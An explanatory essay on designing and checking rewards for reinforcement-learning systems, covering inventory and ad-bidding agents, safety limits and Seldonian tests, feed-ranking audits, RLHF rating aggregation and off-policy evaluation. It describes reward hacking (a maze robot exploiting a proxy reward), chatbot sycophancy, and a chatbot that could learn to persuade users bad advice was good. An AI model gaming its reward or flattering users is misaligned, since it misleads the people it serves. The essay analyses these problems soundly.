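Because the rate is explicit, a reviewer can check how much the result depends on it. In one test, the RL policy's stockout rate was 2.18 points lower than that of the best version of a rival training method, but the RL policy kept stock 2.81 days longer. At two days per point, the lower stockout rate is worth 4.36 days, so the RL policy comes out ahead by 1.55 days. It would come out behind if a point were worth less than about 1.3 days.

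The exchange rate cannot correct for what the proxies leave out. A sold-out day counts the same whether one customer or a thousand left with nothing. The reward also leaves out the effect on suppliers, who may have to make smaller and more frequent deliveries.

Systems trained on the same reward can behave differently. Xie and colleagues trained the same algorithm on the same reward with and without two rules of thumb from classical stock control. One rule makes the policy choose a target stock level and order the shortfall, and the other ties orders to past and forecast demand. After ten rounds of tuning, the version without these rules had a stockout rate 10.10 points higher and kept stock 6.13 days longer. A reviewer who approves a reward therefore still has to examine the trained policy.

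In April 2025, Alibaba extended the system to all of Tmall's international products and 87% of its domestic ones. Compared with a simulation of the old methods under that month's conditions, turnover time fell by about one day for international products and two days for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in stockouts. Alibaba estimates that this saves 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. An earlier pilot had reported far larger improvements, of 0.83 points in stockouts and 9.53 days in turnover time, but Alibaba had picked products with especially bad stock problems, which tend to improve somewhat even without intervention.

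### Four design choices

Setting an objective involves more than choosing proxies and weights. Gilbert and colleagues describe four design choices and link each to a risk, with examples mostly from driverless cars.

One choice is the horizon, or how far ahead the system plans. A car that plans only a moment ahead may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign. A car that plans for junctions miles away may crawl along to save fuel, and impatient drivers stuck behind it may cause accidents. Planning further ahead also takes more information about more people, who may have shared it for other purposes, a risk Gilbert and colleagues call "inappropriate flow". A recommender with a long horizon could learn to recognise when a user is about to log off, and then intervene. A longer horizon would help offset the heavy discounting in commercial systems by making later effects count, but it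 would also give the system more scope to steer people.

Defining a reward risks *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Suppose a designer wants a robot to find its way through a maze and rewards it for getting closer to the exit. If nothing stops the robot from leaving the maze, it may learn to walk around the outside. The designer could reward only a completed run through the maze, but then the robot would get almost no feedback while learning. Designers add intermediate rewards to make learning practical, but these create new ways to hack the reward.

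Designers can look for reward hacking with an *ablation study*, in which they remove one part of the reward, retrain the system and see how its behaviour changes. If removing a minor term changes the behaviour completely, that term had more influence than intended. Designers can also record things the reward ignores, such as whether the robot stayed inside the walls. But an ablation study may leave several workable rewards that define the task differently, and it cannot show which definition is right.

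Designers also decide what information to leave out. A car could track pedestrians' eye movements to predict who will step into the road, or it could keep a standard distance from everyone, which is far easier to learn. Gilbert and colleagues give a real example from supervised learning. Tesla decided to rely on cameras alone for its Autopilot software, while Waymo also uses radar and laser sensors. Tesla did not document how the decision affected things like following distance, so outsiders could not evaluate it. Gilbert and colleagues warn of regulatory capture, which usually means an industry gaining control over its regulator. Here it means that once one company's system dominates the roads, public agencies may redesign roads and rules around what its sensors can detect.

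The last choice is whether to train several agents together. The risk is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working as people or machines adapt to its use as a target. Gilbert and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars of market value. They want designers to show that losses in one part of the system cannot spread to the rest.

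### Bidding agents at Alibaba

Alibaba has measured how competing agents perform under different rewards. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding*, gave each advert on the company's shopping search its own RL agent. Once an hour, the agent chose a multiplier α, which set the advert's bids for that hour:

bid = α × predicted chance of a purchase

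The agent's reward was the value of the purchases its advert brought in. The team compared the agents, at the same level of spending, with Alibaba's existing method, which set bids by keyword.

| Live test | What each agent's reward counted | Purchases per yuan spent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 adverts with no keywords in common | Its own purchases | +35.04% |
| 1,000 adverts | Its own purchases | +6.29% |
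| The same 1,000 adverts | Its own purchases and the group's total | +13.01% |

The team says only that competition could explain the fall from 35.04% to 6.29%. The two tests used different adverts, which could also explain some of the difference. Results for the ten separate adverts ranged from a loss of 9.79% to a gain of 65.19%, so their average is an unreliable benchmark.

The comparison between 6.29% and 13.01% is better evidence, because both results come from the same adverts with different rewards. Adding the shared term roughly doubled the gain. However, the team reports a test from a single day, 5 February 2018, and gives no margin of error.

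Agents that share a reward might hold their bids down together, which would move money from Alibaba to its advertisers. The results show little sign of this, since the cost per click fell by 0.74% with the shared reward and by 3.36% without it. A more serious problem is that the shared reward covered only the thousand adverts in the test. If a shopper bought from one of them instead of from a seller outside the group, the reward counted the whole purchase as a gain.

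### A penalty or a limit

The simplest way to make an RL system avoid a harm is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever the harm occurs. Suppose policy A gets a reward of 100 before penalties and causes 3 harms, while policy B gets 90 and causes 1. The table shows their scores under different penalties.

| Policy | Harms | Original gains, penalty 5 | Gains doubled, penalty 5 | Gains doubled, penalty 10 |
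|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 100 − 15 = 85 | 200 − 15 = 185 | 200 − 30 = 170 |
| B | 1 | 90 − 5 = 85 | 180 − 5 = 175 | 180 − 10 = 170 |

With a penalty of 5 per harm, policies A and B score equally. If business improves and every gain doubles, A scores higher under the same penalty, and the penalty has to rise to 10 to make them equal again. Unless it does, the system accepts more harm, even though nobody decided that harm matters less. With a limit of one harm, the system chooses B in both cases.

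Researchers usually write the problem with a limit as a *constrained Markov decision process*. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action, R is the reward, C is a separate count of harm called the *cost*, and d is the limit. E is the expected value, or the average over everything that might happen.

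A common way to solve this is to let the algorithm adjust the penalty itself. This is the *Lagrangian* method. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest value of (return − λ × cost), where λ is the current penalty, and then updates the penalty:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (cost − d))

The number η controls the size of each adjustment. The penalty rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it, though never to less than zero. In the example, suppose d and η are both 1 and the penalty starts at zero. The algorithm picks A, which exceeds the limit by 2, so the penalty rises to 2. It picks A twice more, and the penalty rises to 4 and then to 6. At 6, A scores 82 and B scores 84, so the algorithm switches to B and the penalty stops rising. If the gains double, the penalty keeps rising until it passes 10.

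A limit on harm would select B even if A gained a million. It also ignores harm below the limit, so a policy that gains 91 with one harm would beat a policy that gains 90 with none. A limit still requires weighing gains against harms, because choosing B over A gives up 5 in gains for each harm avoided, or 10 once the gains double.

### Rare disasters and forbidden actions

The limit in this formula applies to an average. Suppose one policy harms one patient every day, and another harms nobody for 999 days and then harms 1,000 patients on the 1,000th. Both average one harm a day, so both meet a limit of one. Zhao's review of RL in healthcare warns that limiting expected cost may not be enough when a rare violation is severe.

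Discounting can make this worse. The standard formula applies γ to harm as well as reward, so a harm that occurs a year from now may barely count toward the limit. Designers can avoid this by not discounting harm, and they can set separate limits on the worst outcomes or for each group of people.

A huge penalty for a disaster does not solve the problem either. If the penalty is a million and the chance of disaster is one in ten million, the expected penalty is only 0.1, and an extra gain of 0.2 outweighs it. The system may also never encounter the disaster in training, in which case the penalty has no effect on what it learns.

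Some actions are better removed from the system's options. This makes sense when the possible harm is severe or irreversible, when software or a person can recognise the dangerous action before the system takes it, and when an acceptable alternative remains. Giving insulin to someone whose blood sugar is already dangerously low meets all these conditions. Banning single actions works less well when the danger builds up over several steps. Insulin doses that are each safe alone can together push blood sugar too low hours later.

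Kwon and colleagues studied this problem with simulated diabetes patients. They trained eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits, then tested the policies on patients not in the training set. Policies that had met the limits in training often broke them with the new patients, whose bodies responded differently to insulin.

The researchers then added a *shield*, a separate program that checks each recommendation before it reaches the patient. If blood sugar is below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and recommends sugar. If blood sugar is 80 or above, the shield predicts what each likely dose would do over the following hours and steers the policy away from risky ones. For two of the stronger algorithms, the shield increased patients' time in the healthy range by 13% to 14%.

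The predictive check makes a risky dose less likely but doesn't rule it out. The researchers also switched it off when blood sugar was between 60 and 80, where small errors had led to repeated and unnecessary corrections. Low blood sugar begins at 70, so dosing in part of the dangerous range depends on the original policy alone.

### Seldonian algorithms

A limit in training works only as well as the algorithm's estimate of harm. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, a paper that Barto co-wrote, add a check at the end. The user chooses a measure of bad behaviour, g, for which zero or less is acceptable, and a tolerance, δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

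Pr(g(policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A typical one works like this:

1. It divides the available records into two parts.
2. It uses one part to find a candidate policy that should perform well and pass the test.
3. It uses the other part to calculate a cautious upper estimate of g for that candidate.
4. If the upper estimate is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

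One common upper estimate is

average of g + t × (standard deviation ÷ √m)

where m is the number of test records and t is about 1.65 for a tolerance of 5%. Suppose g is the change in the rate of some harm, and the test records show an average of −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 records, the upper estimate is about +0.013, so the candidate fails even though it appears to reduce harm. With 400 records and the same average, the upper estimate is about −0.004 and the candidate passes.

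A tolerance δ of 5% means that if many teams ran the whole procedure on fresh data, at most 5% of them would end up with an unacceptable policy. It does not mean that the policy harms 5% of people. UMass' *AI Safety*, a guide to this research, explains that an algorithm that required certainty could never act.

Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on insulin dosing for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, comparing it with a standard algorithm whose reward penalised low blood sugar. Despite the penalty, the standard algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common. It picked the policy with the best estimated score, and when data are scarce, that estimate is often too high by chance. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more common, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. The user needed to know how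 to recognise a bad outcome in the records, but not which settings were dangerous.

This is an advantage over a penalty, but the guarantee is narrow. In the diabetes test, the guarantee was only that low blood sugar would not become more common than under the existing policy. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) points out that an algorithm that always returns "no solution found" counts as Seldonian. When an algorithm returns that result, the operator may go back to the existing policy, which nobody has shown to be acceptable.

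Rare disasters also remain a problem. If a policy causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 test records have about a 90% chance of containing none. The standard deviation will then be too small, and the formula above will make the policy look safer than it is. Other formulas rely on weaker assumptions but need more data.

Developers can also undermine the test by repeating it. If they try 20 unacceptable candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The guarantee also depends on future users resembling the people in the records, and the new patients in Kwon and colleagues' simulations did not resemble them.

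In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the method to chatbots. They trained two reward models on people's comparisons of answers, one to score helpfulness and one to score harmfulness, whereas InstructGPT had a single reward model. They then trained a language model to be helpful under a deliberately strict limit on harmfulness and ran the safety test on separate prompts. In experiments with three small language models, the method produced models that met the limit with high probability, and it could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods.

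The test checks the average score from the harmfulness model, so one dangerous answer among thousands of harmless ones barely affects the result. The limit is also hard to set, because a comparison shows which of two answers is more harmful, not whether either is acceptable. Adding 10 to every harmfulness score would fit the comparisons equally well, so someone has to decide which score counts as safe.

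### Harms that nobody listed

A limit or safety test requires someone to name the harm beforehand. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar) discusses harms that designers discover only after release. For example, engineers may test carefully that a driverless car avoids collisions and obeys traffic rules, and then find that it speeds through puddles and soaks pedestrians. If the reward covers only travel time and the hazards they tested, driving this way earns the most reward.

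One response is to penalise the system for changing its surroundings:

reward − β × (difference from a baseline)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The baseline might be the state of the world at the start, or the state it would be in if the system had done nothing. With the first baseline, if someone moves a chair after a robot starts work, the robot can earn reward by putting it back. The penalty can also discourage good changes, because a measure of difference alone does not distinguish repairing something from breaking it.

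Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, instead have the system use feedback to learn which side effects people dislike. Their example is a robot that pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug on the way. The designer sets a *slack*, which is how much performance the robot may give up to avoid side effects. If the fastest route takes 10 minutes and the slack is 2 minutes, the robot chooses the least damaging route that takes no more than 12 minutes. If the only clean route takes 100 minutes, the robot still dirties the rug because that route exceeds the limit.

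With slack, the system accepts as much harm as it must to keep performance within the limit, whereas in the constrained problem it gives up as much reward as it must to keep harm within the limit. Accepting harm in this way may be sensible when the harm is to a rug, but Saisubramanian and colleagues say the method does not suit safety-critical harms. People also have to experience or foresee a side effect before they can give feedback on it. If the robot's sensors cannot distinguish rug from floor, the feedback will not help it much. In that case it may be easier to move the rug, and the 2022 paper also develops a method for finding such changes to the environment.

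Safety limits can have side effects. Engineers in Boston had programmed driverless cars not to run into obstacles, so the cars stopped when seagulls refused to move. The engineers later taught the cars to edge forward and startle the birds.

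## Checking the reward against what people value

Nobody can count good videos or good advice the way Alibaba can count the days a product is sold out, so companies that run feeds and chatbots build their rewards from what users do, such as clicking and replying, or from ratings of sample answers. A reviewer can test such a reward by collecting a second measure that the system does not optimise and looking for cases where the two conflict.

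### What people do and what they say they want

*Revealed preferences* are the preferences people show through their choices. *Stated preferences* are what they say they want when asked. A person who says they are tired of celebrity gossip but reads it every evening has a revealed preference for gossip and a stated preference against it.

Economists have usually trusted people's choices more than what they say they want, because giving an answer has no consequences and people may say what makes them look good. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes young adults who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. Some of them may have exaggerated their interest in serious news.

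People choose posts on a feed quickly, and only from those the ranking offers them. They may click because they are curious, bored or angry. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) describes an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but with the second kind they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. Clicks may therefore be a poor guide even for a company that only wants to keep its customers. Survey wording matters too, since "did you enjoy this?" and "was this worth your time?" can favour different recommendations.

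Neither kind of preference covers effects on other people. If a user clicks on false rumours about a neighbour and says on reflection that they want more, the rumours still harm the neighbour.

### The audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested Twitter's ranking against what its users said they wanted. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. In outline, a ranking like this gives each post

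score = Σₖ wₖ × (predicted chance that the user takes action k)

and puts the highest scores at the top. Twitter's algorithm was a ranker, not RL, but the weights wₖ define success, as a reward does, so an RL system trained on the same weights would have the same faults and could pursue them over many steps.

Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. The table compares the algorithm's tweets with the recent ones.

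| Outcome, as judged by the reader | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

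Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small and 0.5 medium. 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the recent ones.

Overall, the algorithm gave users slightly more of what they said they wanted, but it gave them less when the tweets were political. A company that checked only the overall average would have concluded that its reward was fine. Engagement data would not have revealed the problem either, because Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed.

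The audit covers one period, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit may also understate the algorithm's influence. If people had already learned to write angrier tweets because the algorithm spread them, the chronological feed would contain those tweets too.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of about twenty. This feed contained less anger and political hostility than Twitter's. But nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in Twitter's feed.

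Ranking by stated preference could therefore give people a more pleasant feed that challenges them less. The researchers found a partial remedy. Many tweets had tied scores, and breaking the ties in favour of tweets without hostility sharply reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. This rule adds the designers' judgement about what is good for public debate to the users' own preferences. It remains untested on a full platform, which would have far more than twenty tweets to choose from.

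### Angry replies on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for the behaviour that makes the ranking depart from what users value. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter) and asked how much they cared about each of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and personal freedom. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts the users followed, then calculated which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

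They compared these results with each person's values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. People's values correlated at 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.150 with the values the algorithm amplified. The correlation with amplified values was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans.

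Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but they also replied to posts to argue. The published version of Twitter's algorithm gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a post with a 1% chance of an angry reply could score 0.27 and rank above a post with a 20% chance of a like, which scores 0.20. Each argument then leads the algorithm to show the user more posts they are likely to argue with.

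The direct evidence for this explanation is thin. The team recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies with usable labels, from 149 people, and about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. The study is also observational, so it cannot show that replies caused the mismatch.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since supported the explanation. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) quotes him as saying that the reply predictor was the largest cause of "ragebait" and that the company knew it. According to Bier, ragebait fell by an order of magnitude after X gave predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight. He gave no data, but his account suggests that a company can fix part of the problem by changing one weight.

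Researchers have also tried letting users set the weights. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values their feeds should favour, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement ranking. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become echo chambers of people's existing values, a weakness that also appeared in the Twitter audit.

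### What a less hostile feed costs

If hostile posts raise engagement and make users worse off, removing them should lower engagement and lead users to report being better off. Four groups of researchers have changed real feeds to measure the effects. None of the changes used RL, and the one experiment that covered YouTube did not isolate the site's RL component.

- George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues, whose work a co-author describes in ProMarket, hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks in 2022. Their software hid anything that it predicted at least two people in ten would find rude or disrespectful.
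- In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers showed some X users fewer hostile political posts and others more.
- Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. Four promoted constructive or bridge-building posts, and the fifth added news from credible sources.
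- Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a trial, published in 2026, that randomly gave 2,000 Bluesky users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One feed maximised predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one limited the influence of very frequent and extreme posters.

| Change to the feed | People | Effect on use | What users reported |
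|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts hidden (ProMarket) | 742 | Facebook time about −9%; engagement index for all three sites −0.054 standard deviations | Mixed, in a separate survey |
| Fewer hostile posts on X (*Reranking partisan animosity*) | not given here | No measurable change in daily sessions | Anger −5.05 points and sadness −3.68 while using the feed |
| Five constructive rankings (Stray and colleagues) | 9,386 | Facebook −0.37 minutes a day, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Slightly worse experiences; no effect on wellbeing |
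| Extreme posters limited (Northwestern University) | 2,000 in three groups | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing | More enjoyment after the election than with the engagement feed |

Before the election, the engagement feed on Bluesky contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed. Afterwards, it contained nearly 80% more. Yet people with less contentious feeds were about as active as those with more contentious ones. The results may not carry over to other platforms, because Bluesky's users lean left.

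When X users saw fewer hostile posts, their daily sessions did not change measurably. However, The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that they spent less time on the site and gave fewer likes.

The toxicity researchers also ran a survey experiment to test whether lower engagement meant users were worse off. They showed 4,120 people posts of varying toxicity and recorded whether they clicked to see the comments. They then asked how much each person would want to be paid to read similar posts in a future task. Economists call this amount the *willingness to accept*, and a higher amount suggests a worse experience.

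People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click. If clicks measured welfare, these people should also have asked for less money, but the effect on the amount they asked for was mixed, and some toxic posts made people worse off. The experiment therefore gives good reason not to treat clicks as a measure of welfare, but it does not show that toxic posts generally harm readers.

The payment also leaves out effects on people other than the reader. In the browser experiment, people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote less toxic posts themselves, which benefits others. Stray and colleagues found that their rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, but users reported slightly worse experiences. A company that relied only on user surveys might have rejected those rankings even though they were good for society.

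### How ratings become a chatbot's reward

Chatbots differ from these feeds because developers do train them with RL. A reward model like InstructGPT's gives each answer a score r that fits the raters' comparisons:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the best fit puts A's score about 0.41 above B's. The gap would be the same whether all 100 leaned slightly towards A or 60 loved A and 40 found it useless. *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Liu, 2023) argues that this kind of training could benefit society overall, but notes that its net impact depends on whose preferences the model follows.

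Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, under their assumptions, a model trained on comparisons pooled from different raters affects people, on average, as if it picked a rater at random for each question and gave the answer that rater would choose.

Suppose ten people compare a short answer with a detailed one. Nine slightly prefer the short answer, which is worth 1 point more to each of them than the detailed one. The tenth needs the detail, so the detailed answer is worth 20 points more to that person than the short one. The table shows everyone's gain or loss compared with choosing the answer by coin toss.

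| Rule | Chance of the short answer | Each of the nine | The tenth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the ratings | 90% | +0.4 | −8 | −4.4 |
| Maximise the total | 0% | −0.5 | +10 | +5.5 |
| Leave nobody worse off than a coin toss | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pooling does badly because the raters said which answer they preferred but not how much it mattered. Training harder towards the highest-scoring answer would bring the 90% closer to 100% and increase the tenth person's loss. The last rule protects everyone but gives up the whole gain. With many questions, a model can do better than this by favouring different people on different questions.

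Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Training on everyone's pooled data left some people worse off than choosing at random, and so did maximising the total benefit. Setting a minimum benefit for each person kept everyone at or above that level but lowered the average, mostly because satisfying a small number of people meant reducing the benefit to others.

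These estimates rest on a simplified model in which 15 features of an answer determine how much each person likes it. Pooling also has an advantage over some methods that take strength of feeling into account, because no rater can gain by lying about their preferences if raters choose consistently. When an answer affects only the person who asked, a setting for longer answers may be enough. Decisions that affect many people are harder, such as who should receive a donated kidney, which the researchers also studied.

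### Flattery over many conversations

Even a perfect average of the ratings would reflect only what people thought when they gave them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests of single conversations miss harms that build up. They describe a user who keeps asking whether someone is losing interest in them. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. After weeks of hearing it, the user may have put off looking honestly at the relationship, even though no single reply would have received a bad rating.

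Raters also tend to reward agreement, which can teach a model *sycophancy*, or unjustified agreement and praise. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it was too flattering. Anderson and colleagues cite news reports of users whose delusions grew over long exchanges with chatbots that kept affirming them. These reports don't establish how often this happens or whether the users would have become ill anyway.

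Controlled studies give better evidence. Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Science*) found that sycophantic models made people depend more on the system and weakened their intentions to help others. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but that their wellbeing did not improve. Neither result establishes that flattery lowers wellbeing, since the first concerns dependence and intentions and the second shows a lack of benefit from advice, not harm. Together, they suggest that developers should not treat users' trust in a chatbot, or willingness to follow its advice, as evidence that it helps them.

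Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer an optional mode designed for long-term wellbeing. They propose asking consenting users, days or weeks later, how things turned out, repeating the same tests after each major update, and comparing which groups of users the model affirms or challenges. Critics might object that follow-ups are noisy and intrude on privacy, and that a chatbot trained to improve people's lives could become preachy. Anderson and colleagues reply that users should decide whether to use the mode and be able to overrule it, and that companies already optimise for engagement without checking its long-term effects.

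A further risk of training on the follow-ups is that a chatbot rewarded when users report little regret could learn to persuade them that bad advice was good, rather than learn to give better advice. Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them.

### The case for keeping engagement

Platforms can reasonably defend using engagement data. People often click on things because they value them, and every session produces new data at almost no cost. Surveys reach few people, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey, 5,700 to the second and 3,739 to the third, although they found no sign that dropouts biased the results.

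Platforms already use some surveys. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that many companies train models to predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve user retention. Milli and colleagues want companies to add stated preferences to engagement data rather than replace it.

This is a good argument against training a feed on surveys alone, but a weak one against using surveys to check the reward. A check needs a few thousand answers, far fewer than training a feed to rank billions of posts.

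### A practical check

A company can start by randomly giving some users the current feed and others a comparison feed, such as a chronological one or one that gives less weight to replies. It should ask users about individual posts, as in the Twitter audit, to learn which behaviour in the reward is a poor sign of what they value. It should also ask whether their time on the whole feed was well spent, since the young adults in *Understanding the Gap* judged the balance of a feed as well as its separate posts. For a chatbot, the company can compare two versions and ask users some weeks later whether they regret acting on its advice.

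The sample should be random and include people who rarely use the product or have recently left, because a survey of heavy users mostly reaches people the current reward already suits. If the product could affect people who never use it, they need a separate survey. Stray and colleagues offer a workable schedule for feeds. Each week, they put one question, chosen at random from five, into participants' feeds. The company should also repeat the check whenever it changes the reward or releases a new model.

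None of these studies gives a threshold for how large a disagreement should lead a company to change its reward, so the company has to set one before it sees the results. If it decides that the smallest fall in stated value that matters is 0.1 standard deviations, and each person gives one answer, it needs about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting such a fall at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 6,280 per group to detect a fall of 0.05 standard deviations.

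If the current feed produces more engagement but a statistically clear fall in stated value, the company should change the reward. The rule should apply to important groups of users and kinds of content as well as to the average, because in the Twitter audit the problem appeared only in political tweets. Each group and kind of content needs a large enough sample. Testing many of them will produce some false alarms, so the company should repeat the test before acting on a surprising result.

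Survey answers about individual posts can guide changes to the reward. If people who reply to a post usually say they don't want more like it, the weight on replies is too high. But once survey answers become part of the reward, they are a proxy that the system can exploit, so the company should keep at least one question out of training and use it only to check the reward.

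## Estimating effects from past records

A hospital can use records of past treatment to estimate what would have happened if a new policy had chosen the drug doses. This is called *off-policy evaluation* because the records come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. It lets developers compare many policies cheaply without exposing anyone to them, which matters because a hospital cannot try an untested policy on patients just to see how many survive. However, each record shows only what followed the actions people actually took.

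### Reweighting, modelling and combining the two

One approach is to look for records in which people happened to act as the new policy would, and count those records more heavily. This is *importance sampling*. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula:

estimated value = (1/N) × Σₙ wₙRₙ

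wₙ = Πₜ [π(aₜ | sₜ) ÷ b(aₜ | sₜ)]

N is the number of records and Rₙ is the total reward in record n. At each step t, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action in the recorded situation, and b(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the old decision-makers would take it. Π multiplies the ratios for all the steps together. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old decision-makers to take a recorded action, that step doubles the record's weight. If the new policy would never take that action, the record's weight is zero.

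Suppose doctors chose between two drugs by tossing a fair coin at each of 10 steps, and the new policy always picks the first drug. The chance that a patient's record matches the new policy at all 10 steps is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A hospital with 20,000 records would have about 20 that match, each with a weight of 1,024, and the rest would have a weight of zero.

The number of matches also varies by chance. The table shows three ordinary outcomes, in each of which 80% of the matching patients survived.

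| Matching records | Survivors | Basic formula | Divide by total weight | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 61.4% | 80% | 81.2% |
| 20 | 16 | 81.9% | 80% | 79.9% |
| 25 | 20 | 102.4% | 80% | 78.6% |

The basic formula is right on average, but here it can give a survival rate above 100%. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the total weight instead of by N, which keeps the estimate between 0% and 100% but introduces some bias in small samples.

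Another approach is to build a model that predicts what happens after each action, and use it to calculate how patients would do under the new policy. This uses every record, so chance affects the estimate less, but the predictions may be wrong for actions that doctors rarely took. Gottesman and colleagues built such a model of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The estimated value of the model's best policy was about 70, on a scale where about 50 meant that every patient survived a stay of typical length.

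Developers should be especially wary of the values an RL algorithm calculates during training. Picking the highest estimates favours overestimates, as it did in the simulated insulin test. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) found that, in about 450 training runs on stroke records, these values were 5 to 131 times as high as those from a separate evaluation.

*Doubly robust* estimation starts with a model's prediction and uses the matching records to correct it. In simplified form, it is

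model's prediction + (1/N) × Σₙ wₙ(Rₙ − model's prediction for record n)

In the table, the model predicted 85% survival, the matching patients did 5 points worse, and the correction brought the estimate down to about 80%. With enough data, the method gives the right answer if either the model or the weights are right, but it can still be very wrong if neither is.

### Effective sample size and lower bounds

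The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give an estimate of the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σₙ wₙ)² ÷ Σₙ wₙ²

Twenty records with equal weights have an effective sample size of 20. Five records with weights of 8, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of only 2.1, because the first record has two-thirds of the total weight.

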